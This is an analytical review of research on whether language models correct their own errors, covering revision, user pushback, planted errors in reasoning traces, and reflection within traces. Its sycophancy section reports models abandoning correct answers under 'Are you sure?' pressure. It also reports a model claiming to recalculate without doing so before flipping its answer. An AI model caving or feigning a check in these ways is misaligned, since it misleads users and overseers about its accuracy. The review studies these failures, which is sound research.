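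The largest gains were on SAT problems. Each problem lists conditions such as "A is true or B is false" and asks for true or false values that satisfy all of them. Finding these values can take a long search, but checking them only requires going through the list. Revision removed about two-thirds of the errors on average. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy rose from 75.6% to 93.6%, and Mistral Large's from 34.6% to 65.0%.

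Stav and colleagues report all four outcomes of revision, so it is possible to work out recovery and harm rates. Here they are for one model, DeepSeek V3.1, on three of the tests. (BBEH is a collection of hard reasoning tasks, here the ones without multiple-choice options, and Humanity's Last Exam consists of expert-level questions, here multiple-choice.)

| Test | Before | After | Recovery rate | Harm rate |
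|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | 78.6% | 92.7% | 68% | 0.5% |
| BBEH | 35.3% | 47.0% | 22% | 7% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 13.5% | 20.0% | 17% | 63% |

Accuracy rose on all three tests. On SAT problems, the model corrected most of its errors and kept almost all its right answers. On Humanity's Last Exam, however, it changed nearly two-thirds of its right answers to wrong ones, and its accuracy rose only because so few of its answers had been right at first. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 77% of its right answers to wrong ones on the same exam, yet its accuracy still rose from 11.0% to 13.5%.

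Differences between the tasks therefore explain much of the disagreement with Zhang. To check a BoolQ answer, a model has to reread the passage and make much the same judgement again, whereas a SAT answer can be tested directly. Stav and colleagues found further support within BBEH by having two other models rate how easily answers to each sub-task could be verified and how much reasoning the sub-task required. Gains were larger on sub-tasks rated higher for verifiability (a correlation of 0.65) and for reasoning (0.54). Sub-tasks rated low on both, such as recommending a film, showed little gain or a loss. These correlations are only suggestive, because the ratings came from models and may reflect their biases.

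The effect of revision also depends on the model. Gemini Pro had little left to correct and improved by only about a point on BBEH. Mistral was so poor at the word game Wordle that revision did not help. In Codenames, where a player gives a one-word clue to a group of target words, Claude Haiku 4.5 revised indiscriminately, replacing its clue in about 99% of turns, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89.

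### A fluent reflection and the same mistake

Most of these tasks have a single right answer. In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) gave eight models the more open-ended task of coming up with new questions for the Cognitive Reflection Test, a psychological test made up of trick questions. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. The obvious price for the ball is 10 cents, but the right one is 5 cents. The models had to write questions that worked the same way in half the sessions and find them in the other half. They could not copy any from the published tests.

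In each of 64 sessions, a model submitted four questions. Three language models judged them, and a question failed if any judge found a fault. The model then had to explain the failures and write advice for itself before trying again. The average share of valid questions rose from 23.0% to 44.1%.

This improvement is weaker evidence of reflection than it looks. The models retried only the questions they had failed and kept the answers that had passed, so their scores could not fall. Retrying without reflection did about as well as retrying with two of the three kinds of written advice. The third kind, an explanation of the failure, did better on average, but its advantage was not statistically significant in six of the eight models.

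Of 567 second attempts that failed, 484 (85.36%) fell into the same category of failure as the original. Some repetition is expected because a few categories, such as copying an existing question, account for most failures. Weatherhead and colleagues estimated that chance alone would produce a rate of 74.69%. The observed rate is about 11 points higher, which is clear evidence of repetition but a much smaller effect than 85.36% suggests on its own.

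One of their examples shows that a model can reflect fluently without correcting its error. OpenAI's o4-mini considered a well-known riddle about lily pads that double in area every day. It falsely stated that the riddle was not part of the Cognitive Reflection Test and submitted it. On the second attempt, it gave the same justification and submitted the riddle again. The model mentioned the rule against copying both times but did not apply it correctly either time.

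These models date from 2025 or earlier, and the evidence comes from one unusual task, scored by judges that agreed only moderately with human markers. Even so, the comparison with a plain retry is a strong reason not to assume that a reflection caused the improvement that followed it.

### When a user pushes back

People using a chatbot are more likely to write "are you sure?" than to ask for a structured review, and that question gives the model no new information. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for the tendency to side with a user at the expense of accuracy.

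In *Certainty robustness*, Saadat and Nemzer (2026) asked four models 200 maths and reasoning questions, then replied to each answer with "Are you sure?" or, in a separate conversation, "You are wrong!". The table gives the number of right answers and, in brackets, how many answers changed from wrong to right and from right to wrong.

| Model | First answer | After "Are you sure?" | After "You are wrong!" |
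|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 67 (6 repaired, 72 spoiled) | 114 (11 repaired, 30 spoiled) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 132 (10 repaired, 9 spoiled) | 49 (11 repaired, 93 spoiled) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 174 (7 repaired, 2 spoiled) | 166 (11 repaired, 14 spoiled) |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 79 (12 repaired, 6 spoiled) | 77 (18 repaired, 14 spoiled) |

GPT-5.2 abandoned more than half of its correct answers when asked a three-word question, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 abandoned 71% of its correct answers when flatly contradicted. Neither phrase had a large effect on both models, so a model that keeps its answers under one kind of pressure may change them under another. Saadat and Nemzer suggest that training on human ratings is partly responsible, since raters may prefer a reply that apologises and offers an alternative to one that keeps the original answer.

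Other studies find smaller effects. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), "Are you sure?" changed 4% to 11% of answers, while a user's explicit false claim changed 15% to 34%. *Not One Belief* (2026) found that, on short factual questions, empty challenges turned right answers wrong but did not correct wrong ones. That makes sense, because a model has no working to recheck on a question of fact. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) found that larger models, and those optimised for reasoning, gave in to users less often over several turns.

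Some published rates also combine corrections with capitulations. According to *PARROT* (2025), an earlier benchmark called SycEval reported sycophancy in about 58% of cases, but most of these were changes from wrong answers to right ones. The wording of the challenge is another complication. One of SycEval's prompts, reproduced in *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), tells the model that it is wrong and demands a concise reply, which leaves it little room to check its answer.

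Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, dealt with several of these problems in tests of eleven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They replayed the same question and answer with and without a line of pushback, and counted only the additional answer changes that the pushback produced. On questions about whether an action was morally wrong, "Are you sure?" increased the rate of changed answers by at most three percentage points on average, while stating the opposite opinion increased it by 12 to 13. The effects were about 40 points larger on questions where the model's answers had varied between attempts than on questions where they had always agreed.

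They also gave six of the models arithmetic problems, where a change can be checked to see if it was a correction. Under pressure, Claude Sonnet 4.6 abandoned wrong answers far more often than right ones, usually by redoing the calculation. Its replies contained visible calculation 15% of the time without pressure and between 70% and 91% of the time under most of the polite challenges. Roughly nine in ten of the replies with calculation ended up correct. The challenges prompted the model to do work it had skipped, even though the user had supplied no new information.

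Claude Haiku 4.5 gave way under the same pressure. When a user expressed a fairly confident opposing opinion, 98% of its replies without visible calculation switched sides, and it abandoned right answers more often than wrong ones. In one problem, it had to say whether a counter would end above or below 93.5. The true value was 87. The model miscalculated it as 93 but still correctly answered "smaller". When the user favoured "larger", the model wrote "Let me recalculate more carefully", showed no calculation, gave a new value of 94 and changed its answer to "larger".

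A model can also be confident in a revised answer that is wrong. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) studies pressure from other participants in a conversation. In that study, models that abandoned a right answer gave the new, wrong one an average probability of 0.92, up from 0.06 before the pressure.

Some of the newest models hardly ever change their answers. In Huang and Zhang's main test on the moral questions, GPT-6 Astra changed its answer twice in 24,000 replays, and Claude Opus 5's answers did not measurably shift when a user stated the opposite opinion. This is a large change from the behaviour of GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the tasks were different. Because moral questions have no answer key, the result can't show whether these models would abandon a wrong answer.

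## Can models repair an error planted in their own work?

Researchers can interpret an unchanged answer more easily when they know it contains an error, and they can ensure this by planting one. In the ticket problem, they could begin the model's reply with "Each ticket comes to £17, so six cost £102" and leave the reply unfinished. The model then has to continue from the mistake as though the mistake were its own.

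Researchers plant errors so that they know what the mistake is and where it occurs, and can compare models on the same one. Natural errors make this comparison harder, because strong models make few of them on easy problems and different models make different ones. *Can Large Reasoning Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?* (2025) uses a typical method, in which GPT-4o-mini wrote an opening step with exactly one subtle error for each of 100 maths problems. Most of the experiments use open-weight models, because many commercial services don't let researchers write the start of the model's reply.

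Every item in these tests starts wrong, so they give a recovery rate but no harm rate.

### The same error in two places

Do models miss their errors because they don't know better, or because the errors are in their own text? Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, put identical errors in two places, the user's message and the model's own unfinished reply. The main experiment covered 14 open models that were not reasoning models or had their reasoning mode switched off. It used three sets of problems, from simple to complex:

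- SCLI5 has 286 trivial questions with wrong answers, such as "1 + 1 is 3".
- GSM8K-SC has 1,313 school maths problems. GPT-4.1 put one mistake into the working of each and followed it through to a wrong answer.
- PRM800K-SC has 448 harder maths problems with wrong solutions that a version of GPT-4 really produced.

Tsui defines the blind-spot rate as

$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{P(\text{right} \mid \text{error in the model's reply})}{P(\text{right} \mid \text{error in the user's message})}$$

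A rate of 0 means the model repairs errors equally well in its own reply and in the user's message, and a rate of 1 means it repairs only the user's errors. The average was 64.5%. The table gives the average share of correct final answers, including in a third condition where Tsui added "Wait" after the error in the model's reply.

| Test | Error in user's message | Error in model's reply | Error in model's reply, then "Wait" |
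|---|---|---|---|
| SCLI5 | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| GSM8K-SC | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| PRM800K-SC | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

Repair rates varied enormously between models, which the averages don't show. Llama 4 Scout repaired 97.6% of the trivial errors in its own replies, while Qwen3-14B repaired 0.4%. Qwen3-14B can surely answer 1 + 1, so a lack of knowledge can't explain its low rate. Closed models can also have trouble repairing their own errors. Claude Sonnet 4 got 99.7% of the trivial questions right when the error was the user's, but 42.7% when the error was its own.

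However, the two conditions differ in more than whose error it is. The model has to reply to a user's message, so it can solve the problem from the beginning. A reply that already contains "The answer is 3" looks finished, and the most likely continuation may be to stop. Stopping there doesn't necessarily mean the model checked the answer and judged it correct.

Ownership of the error does seem to matter in itself. Tsui altered the internal activity of Llama-3.1-8B to look more like its activity when the error was in a user's message, without changing the text. The model's recovery rate on GSM8K-SC rose from 1.9% to 25.8%, while a random alteration of the same size had no effect. The 25.8% rate is still well below the 65.2% the model scored when the error really was in the user's message.

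### What the added "Wait" does

Adding "Wait" reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%, from 64.5% to about 7%. The 89.3% is not the share of errors repaired. On PRM800K-SC, about half of the answers were still wrong, but the models also failed on many of those problems when the error was the user's.

In this experiment, adding the reflective marker "Wait" did lead to functional revision, at least when models had an error to correct. The models could already make the repair, and adding "Wait" prompted them to start. Tsui found that it nearly closed the gap with reasoning models, which showed little or no blind spot. DeepSeek-V3 averaged 56.7% across the three tests without "Wait" and 90.2% with it, while DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model built on V3, scored 90.8%. A larger gap remained for Qwen3-32B, which rose from 4.5% to 79.3% with "Wait", compared with 89.4% in its reasoning mode.

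Part of the benefit of "Wait" may come from making the model write more. "Wait" raised the recovery rate on GSM8K-SC from 18.3% to 79.6%, while "But" and "However" raised it to about 60%. The choice of word therefore matters too, but all three words signal a change of direction, so a neutral word that only kept the reply going would be a better comparison.

A "wait" that an experimenter inserts also differs greatly from one that a model writes. Tsui knew that every reply contained an error and put the word straight after it. A model working alone has to produce the word at the right moment, which these models were failing to do. The result is therefore little evidence of whether a "wait" in an ordinary trace helps the model correct itself.

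### How robust is recovery?

Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*. They report "robust" self-correction within a single reply, even in models without special training for reasoning. Each of seven models wrote the first 100 tokens of a solution. A separate model, Llama 3.1 405B, then changed part of it, such as a decimal point, an operator or a key phrase, and the original model continued from the altered text.

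In one problem, a worker called Eliza earned 1.2 times her normal pay for overtime. The altered text used 1.5 instead. Llama 3.3 70B first calculated an hourly rate of $15, then identified the mismatch with the problem and corrected the rate to $12. Other models wrote "Wait a minute" or made the correction without comment.

The accuracy figures are less encouraging than the word "robust". Here are six of the seven models. (MATH-500 is a set of competition problems.)

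| Model | GSM8K, no planted error | GSM8K, planted error | MATH-500, no planted error | MATH-500, planted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 88.0% | 10.8% | 59.0% | 18.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 90.8% | 12.1% | 57.8% | 25.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4% | 43.1% | 75.0% | 52.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.1% | 41.8% | 85.1% | 54.0% |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 95.2% | 66.4% | 85.5% | 61.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.4% | 89.3% | 91.9% | 90.0% |

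A planted error lowered the models' GSM8K scores by an average of 61.6 percentage points, excluding DeepSeek-R1. Silver and colleagues show that every model they tested can repair such errors, but not that the models do so reliably. Their results don't really conflict with Tsui's, and the two papers differ mostly in whether they emphasise the successes or the failures. Llama 3.3 70B recovered on 43.1% of Silver and colleagues' problems and 27.5% of Tsui's GSM8K-SC problems, while Qwen 2.5 72B recovered on 41.8% and 58.0%.

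Larger models generally coped better with planted errors. Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) found the same across 13 models in *Fragile Thoughts*. Planted maths errors reduced small models' accuracy by 50% to 60%, and large models' accuracy by far less. Unit-conversion errors remained a problem for models of every size.

Studies of reasoning models do conflict. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, planted whole passages of bad reasoning in the traces of models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (smaller models trained on its output). The passages were empty rambling, solutions to an unrelated question, solutions to a slightly altered version of the original question, or attempts at the original question that reached a wrong answer. Performance fell in every case, by up to 92% of its original level.

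The larger models were nearly perfect at recognising irrelevant reasoning when asked to judge it, but still followed it when it appeared in their own traces. When the traces opened with short irrelevant text, the smallest model did 1.3 times as well as the largest. Telling the models to look for mistakes had almost no effect. Adding "But wait, let me think again" raised accuracy by 15 to 34 points when the planted text was a wrong solution or a full-length solution to an altered question. Even then, accuracy reached only about half of what the models achieved with no interference.

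Yang, Lee and colleagues also read 30 of the 70-billion-parameter model's failures after short irrelevant openings. In 29 of them, the model re-evaluated its work at least once, but it checked details of the irrelevant problem without noticing that it was solving the wrong one. These checks are examples of performed self-correction, although 30 failures from one model don't show how common it is elsewhere.

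von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, found nearly the reverse. They started from the correct traces of nine reasoning models, cut each one off at five different points and inserted a fault, such as a wrong step or an invented mathematical fact. In most conditions the models almost always recovered, meaning that at least five of eight continuations reached the right answer. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, did worst.

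Von Recum and colleagues argue that the earlier experiment was closer to an attack on the prompt, because it replaced the start of the model's reasoning with text the model had not written. Their own data suggest that authorship isn't the main cause, since QwQ-32B recovered in 97.1% of cases when it took over a trace from the 1.5-billion-parameter model, against 99.3% with its own traces. Style may matter more. In Silver and colleagues' experiment, the preview version of QwQ fell from 66.4% to 24.0% on GSM8K when another model had written the opening, apparently because the unfamiliar style did not trigger its usual self-checking.

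The amount of correct reasoning around the error is probably a bigger part of the explanation. Von Recum and colleagues usually changed one step in an otherwise correct trace, and used only problems that every model had already solved. In the other study, a model could be given a complete but wrong solution, including a final answer, with no correct reasoning to return to.

In this setting, few errors were left for the forced "Wait" to fix. On logic problems, it raised recovery by about one point or less after a wrong step or invented fact, but by 7 to 21 points after the start of an unrelated train of thought. When the inserted steps were correct, it changed the result by less than 0.6 points. This is some evidence that forcing "Wait" does little harm to correct work, at least in models that already check themselves.

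### Detecting, locating and correcting

Correcting the £102 answer could involve three separate abilities: recognising that it is wrong, finding the line that charges the fee on every ticket, and working out £87. Li tested these abilities separately, using the models' own errors instead of planted ones. Three models each attempted 500 of the more complex GSM8K problems. Each then judged whether its wrong solutions were correct, and tried to correct them with and without a hint about where the error was.

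| Model | Initial accuracy | Errors | Detected | Corrected | Corrected with a hint | Corrected within three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 94.0% | 30 | 56.7% | 16.7% | 26.7% | 20.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 66.4% | 168 | 81.5% | 26.8% | 15.5% | 67.9% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 70.4% | 148 | 10.1% | 29.1% | 12.8% | 60.8% |

Detection rates were a poor predictor of correction rates. GPT-3.5 detected four-fifths of its errors and corrected about a quarter, while Claude detected a tenth and corrected more than that. Claude could correct errors it had not detected because a model asked to check its work may solve the problem again and get a different answer. Repeated solving could also account for much of the gain over three rounds. If each round corrected the same share of the remaining errors as the first, and no corrected answer became wrong again, GPT-3.5 would correct 61% of its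 errors by the third round and Claude 64%.

GPT-3.5's high detection rate covers only wrong solutions, so it may partly reflect a habit of calling solutions incorrect.

Li attributes the weaker models' higher recovery rates to error depth. On this account, weaker models make more shallow errors, such as arithmetic slips, which they can fix by rechecking. Stronger models make fewer errors, but these are more often misreadings of the problem or faults of logic, and a model that rechecks its work from the same misreading will repeat the error. Calculation errors made up 62% of GPT-3.5's mistakes and 22% of DeepSeek's.

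The idea is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. DeepSeek made only 30 errors and repaired five, so the 95% interval for its repair rate runs from 6% to 35% and overlaps with those of both weaker models. The models also classified their own errors, and those classifications are hard to trust because one model could detect only a tenth of its mistakes. DeepSeek's reported shares of 44%, 33% and 22% can't come from 30 errors but are consistent with nine, so the classification may be based on a very small sample.

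The hints also came from the models. Li concludes that the hints made correction worse for all three models, but DeepSeek's repairs rose from five to eight. Tyen and colleagues found in 2024, as cited by von Recum and colleagues, that models struggled to find errors but could fix them when told where they were. Li's result doesn't contradict this, because a wrong hint could easily mislead a model. Reasoning models have since become much better at finding errors. On Tyen and colleagues' benchmark, GPT-4 located the first error in 17% to 62% of cases, depending on the task, and OpenAI's o3 in 64% to 92%.

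A model may also repair an error without mentioning it. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) planted a wrong claim in a model's working, told the model to audit its reasoning, and counted how often it explicitly identified the claim as wrong. They then presented the same claim, word for word, as a user's message, a tool's output or a stored memory. In 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, at least one of these changes significantly raised the rate, with gains of 23 to 93 percentage points. For example, Qwen2.5-72B flagged 16.7% of wrong claims in maths problems when they appeared in its own working and 70.0% when they appeared as memories.

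The final answers changed much less, because the models often reached the right answer without commenting on the wrong claim. With only 30 problems per combination, differences of up to 17 points were not statistically significant, so a moderate effect on accuracy remains possible. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a similar pattern, in which a reasoning model's working stays corrupted by a planted error but its final answer is right.

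This appears to conflict with Tsui's finding that the location of an error strongly affects the answer. The instruction to audit probably explains much of the difference, since it can lead the model to redo the work wherever the error is. In a separate test by Chen and colleagues, which used a neutral prompt, Qwen2.5-72B gave a wrong claim from its own working as its final answer about 83% of the time, but almost never did so when the claim came from outside.

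### Are planted errors like a model's own?

Tsui showed three small models their own natural errors as if a user had made them, so any blind spot for their own text should not have mattered. The models still corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of these errors. Two of them did much better on the planted GSM8K-SC errors in a user's message, with Llama-3.1-8B correcting 65.2% and Qwen2.5-7B correcting 89.5%.

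Some of this gap comes from the choice of problems. Natural errors occur only on problems the model got wrong, while an error can be planted in the solution to a problem it would otherwise solve. Difficulty alone doesn't seem to explain the gap, though. When Tsui removed the two hardest sources of problems from one of the collections, the models still corrected only 10.5% to 12.5% of their errors.

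A planted slip is also text that the model was unlikely to write. If a model gives a low probability to "Each ticket comes to £17", the sentence may stand out when the model continues from it. If the model had misread the fee on its own, it would have found the same sentence likely, and it would still be misreading the fee when it checked its work. Silver and colleagues acknowledge that their planted errors may be artificially easy to recover from for this reason. High recovery rates from isolated slips therefore probably overstate how well models recover from natural mistakes.

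They suggest planting wrong continuations to which the model already assigns a high probability. These errors would be more like the model's own mistakes, and their location would still be known, which is what makes planted errors useful. This method requires access to the model's token probabilities, which the commercial services they used did not provide.

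## How often does reflection inside a reasoning trace change the answer?

In ordinary reasoning traces, where nobody has planted an error, a model's final answer rarely differs from the first one it reached. To judge self-correction from this, we also need to know how many of the first answers were wrong, because the model's checks may have had nothing to find.

### Counting the answers in a trace

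Kang and colleagues collected traces from eight open-weight reasoning models with 7 billion to 685 billion parameters. The problems came from five sets of competition maths: AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC, Olympiad Bench and MATH-500. Each AIME set has only 30 problems, so every model attempted each one 32 times. It attempted each of the 83 AMC problems four times and every other problem once. This gave 3,427 traces per model, and 56% of them were attempts at the 60 AIME problems.

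A second model, gpt-oss-120b, then read each question and its trace line by line. It recorded every line that stated a candidate answer, or that gave one after a single trivial step such as taking a remainder. It did not have to solve the problem. A program marked each candidate right or wrong, and Kang and colleagues treated the text between two consecutive candidates as one reflection. Reflections fall into five types, shown here with prices from the ticket problem.

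| Change in the answer | Example | Type of reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Right to right | £87, then £87 | confirmatory |
| Wrong to the same wrong answer | £102, then £102 | confirmatory |
| Wrong to right | £102, then £87 | corrective |
| Wrong to a different wrong answer | £102, then £99 | neither |
| Right to wrong | £87, then £102 | neither |

Kang and colleagues found that over 90% of reflections confirmed the earlier answer, while the share that corrected it was mostly below 2%. They report that the text after the first candidate answer made up 16.8% to 47.8% of a model's tokens, though the averages in their detailed results range from 15% to 41%. The final answers were only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points more accurate than the first ones. Kang and colleagues conclude that a model's accuracy depends mainly on its first try.

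Four people checked 426 of the extracted candidates and judged 94% correct. They saw only lines the extractor had picked out, so their check can't measure how many answers the extractor missed.

### How many corrections were possible?

Even a model that corrected every mistake would have a low share of corrective reflections. Suppose a model's first answer is right on 80 of 100 problems, and each trace contains five candidate answers, about the average for Qwen3-8B. Each trace then has four reflections, for a total of 400. If the model corrected all 20 wrong answers at the first reflection and then kept the right answers, 20 reflections would be corrective and 380 confirmatory. The corrective share would be 5%, and a share of 2% looks much less bad compared with that maximum.

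The extraction rules lower the share further because they count every restatement of an answer as a new candidate. If a model writes £102, corrects it to £87, and then repeats £87 twice while writing up its answer, the trace contains one corrective reflection and two confirmatory ones, even though the repetitions may not involve any checking.

The gain in accuracy is also easier to judge relative to the number of errors. If accuracy rises from 80% to 83%, the model has corrected at least 3 of every 20 wrong answers, or 15%, and more if it also changed some right answers to wrong ones. For Kang and colleagues' results, the last three columns of the table give the net share of first-answer errors corrected, which is the gain in accuracy divided by the initial error rate.

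| Model | First answer right | Final answer right | Net repair, all five sets | Net repair, AIME 2024 | Net repair, MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-7B-RL | 78.8% | 81.2% | 11% | 0% | 45% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 61.5% | 64.4% | 8% | −3% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 62.3% | 65.1% | 7% | 2% | 29% |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.2% | 84.7% | 19% | 2% | 67% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 79.8% | 81.4% | 8% | 7% | 34% |
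| gpt-oss-20b | 79.3% | 82.4% | 15% | 9% | 33% |
| Magistral-Small | 82.0% | 85.0% | 17% | 2% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 89.1% | 90.6% | 14% | 4% | 67% |

Overall, reflection repaired between 7% and 19% of the errors. On MATH-500, the easiest set, two models repaired two-thirds of their errors. On AIME 2024, reflection brought almost no improvement, and one model lost accuracy. The pooled count of reflection types gives most weight to AIME, where reflection helped least.

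Kang and colleagues also found that models reflected more on easier problems, which they take as a sign that reflection is poorly matched to difficulty. Magistral-Small, for example, averaged 9.3 candidate answers per trace on MATH-500 and 3.9 on AIME 2024. Two of the eight models, gpt-oss-20b and the distilled Qwen, didn't follow the pattern. But reflection repaired a larger share of errors on MATH-500 than on any other benchmark, so the extra checking was not obviously wasted.

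Some of these repairs may not be real. If the extractor mistakes an intermediate result for the model's first answer, it records an error that the model never made, followed by a correction. About 6% of the extracted candidates were faulty, which is a large share when the gains are under 4 points.

Another experiment gives some idea of how much the reflections improved accuracy. Kang and colleagues trained a small model to detect candidate answers as Qwen3-8B wrote, and stopped the reasoning at the first one. This saved 30% of the tokens but lowered average accuracy from 84.7% to 80.9%. On MATH-500, it saved about half of the tokens, but the error rate more than doubled, from 2.6% to 5.6%. The detector may sometimes have stopped the model before it had reached an answer, which would exaggerate the loss. Even so, a developer who cut off the "mostly confirmatory" text would get more wrong answers.

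The evidence supports the claim that first answers matter most, and Kang and colleagues' training experiments are consistent with that claim. But the evidence does not show that these models can't correct themselves.

### Traces that change course

A model may also change its method before it has reached any answer. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) looked for such changes in more than a million traces. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, with reinforcement learning on maths, cryptic crosswords and Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the player slides vehicles aside to free a trapped car. They also trained two larger models on maths. At regular points during training, each model attempted the same test problems eight times at each of four temperatures.

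Their detector worked in two stages. A program first searched for words of reconsideration, such as "wait", "actually" or "I was wrong". GPT-4o then judged whether the model had revised its earlier plan, for example by rejecting a hypothesis or switching method. A trace counted as containing a "reasoning shift" only if it passed both stages, and doubtful cases counted as having none. The detector therefore excluded traces where the model wrote "wait" but kept its plan, as well as those where it changed method without using any words of reconsideration.

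GPT-4o agreed with the majority of human annotators on 18 of 20 test traces. The annotators agreed with one another only about 70% of the time, so a shift is hard to recognise.

| Model and task | Traces with a shift | Right without a shift | Right with a shift | Difference in points | Difference within problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, crosswords | 1.2% | 9.6% | 20.1% | +10.5 | +3.3 |
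| Qwen2.5-1.5B, maths | 2.6% | 32.7% | 14.4% | −18.4 | −8.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Rush Hour | 14.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, maths | 1.5% | 66.1% | 28.2% | −37.9 | −8.3 |
| Llama 3.1-8B, maths | 5.0% | 45.7% | 28.2% | −17.6 | −5.3 |

Shifts occurred in 6.3% of all traces. Traces with a shift were correct 6.6% of the time, compared with 29.0% for the rest. Both the shift rate and the accuracy gap depend heavily on Rush Hour, which the small model almost never solved. By the counts in the table, Rush Hour accounted for about 70% of all shifts. Without it, shifts occurred in about 2.8% of traces, and accuracy was still much lower with a shift (about 22%) than without one (about 40%).

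### Do shifts cause errors?

Problem difficulty could produce this gap even if shifts did not reduce accuracy, because harder problems make both shifts and wrong answers more likely.

Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts at easy problems, getting 90% right and shifting in 1%, and 1,000 attempts at hard problems, getting 10% right and shifting in 9%. Suppose also that shifting has no effect on accuracy. The traces with a shift will consist of 10 easy attempts, 9 of them right, and 90 hard attempts, also with 9 right. Their accuracy will be 18%, compared with about 52% for traces without a shift.

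d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro dealt with this by giving every problem its own baseline in a regression (a method called problem fixed effects). The estimate then depends on comparisons between attempts at the same problem. The last column of the table shows the results, which also adjust for temperature. In maths, the control removed more than half of the gap for the smallest model and more than three-quarters for Qwen2.5-7B, but traces with a shift were still 5 to 8 points less accurate. The difference on crosswords was not statistically significant.

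The remaining gap doesn't show that shifts cause errors, because shifts may be more common in attempts that are already going badly. For example, an attempt on the right track might succeed 80% of the time and rarely include a shift, while an attempt that has run into a contradiction might succeed 5% of the time if the model carries on and 25% of the time if it changes course. Traces with a shift would then be far less accurate than the others, even though changing course had made success five times as likely. To measure the effect of a shift, researchers would need to take many attempts that had reached the same point and make only some of them change course.

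This also explains why the result is compatible with the gains Kang and colleagues found. They compared the first and last answers within each trace, which held the problem's difficulty constant. Reconsidering can improve a model's chances on a hard problem and still leave them lower than on an easier one.

The maths prompt may also have made shifts less useful by imposing a 750-token limit, which leaves little room for a second method. In Kang and colleagues' study, even the most concise model used over 1,000 tokens on average to reach its first answer on MATH-500. Results from such short traces may not apply to models that reason at length.

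The wording alone had a weaker association with errors. In one comparison on maths with the smallest model, traces containing any word from the list were 4.0 points less accurate than the rest, while those that GPT-4o also judged to contain a real change of plan were 13.9 points less accurate. We would expect this if models change plans mostly when they are in serious difficulty, but write "actually" for many reasons.

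The paper also sets a stricter test for an "aha moment" on a given problem. At all earlier points in training, the model must have failed the problem and seldom shifted, and its traces with a shift must now be more accurate than its traces overall. Such cases were rare. Two of the paper's examples each depend on a single attempt out of eight, which was the only one with a shift and the only one marked right. One of those attempts gave −1/27 as the answer to a question that asked for a sum of absolute values, which can't be negative, so the marking appears to be wrong.

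### Two shift rates for DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek's reports made the "aha moment" famous, so d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro also tested DeepSeek-R1 on MATH-500. The model's shift rate is below 1% in parts of their paper, but about 5% in the fullest set of results.

The low figures come from a run with one trace per problem at two temperatures. There were three shifts in 500 traces at one temperature and two in 500 at the other. The high figures come from a run with eight traces per problem at five temperatures, including the original two, with 188 to 207 shifts in every 4,000 traces. Taking more samples shouldn't make the estimate ten times larger. Chance is also an implausible explanation, because a 5% rate would produce about 25 shifts in 500 traces. Something must have changed in how the researchers generated or labelled the traces, although the paper describes the same detector for both runs.

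The rates for the smallest model are also inconsistent. For maths at the same temperature, one table gives 2.2% and another 0.3%. The finding that maths traces with a shift are less accurate is much more reliable than any estimate of how common such traces are.

Neither run is good evidence of how DeepSeek-R1 normally reasons. In the larger one, the model got only 53% to 56% of the problems right when it didn't shift, while a later version scored 98.4% in Kang and colleagues' study. The token limit and the strict matching of answers probably explain much of the difference. The detector also read only the first 4,096 characters of each trace, or roughly 1,000 tokens. DeepSeek-R1's traces were unusually short if they stayed within the token limit, and if they didn't, the detector could have missed most of the reflection.

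### Checking without a diagnosis

Even when a model checks its work, the check may be too shallow to find the error. In *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) divided reasoning traces, mostly from DeepSeek-R1, into paragraphs and labelled each paragraph by the kind of thinking it expressed. They distinguished self-monitoring (looking for mistakes) from causal attribution (working out why an attempt failed).

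In one trace, the model detected that the coordinates supplied with a geometry problem gave a whole triangle an area of 81, although the problem gave an area of 288 for part of it. It determined that the coordinates were only for drawing the diagram and started again without them. Such diagnosis was rare, and most reflection consisted of self-monitoring alone.

Reflection appeared in 23.3% of the steps in correct traces and 22.1% in incorrect ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. Correct traces did contain more steps that restated or organised earlier results.

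Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model, supplied most of the labels. It agreed well with human experts overall, but less well on rare categories, including causal attribution. The estimate of how rarely models diagnose their mistakes is therefore less reliable than the finding that self-monitoring is common.

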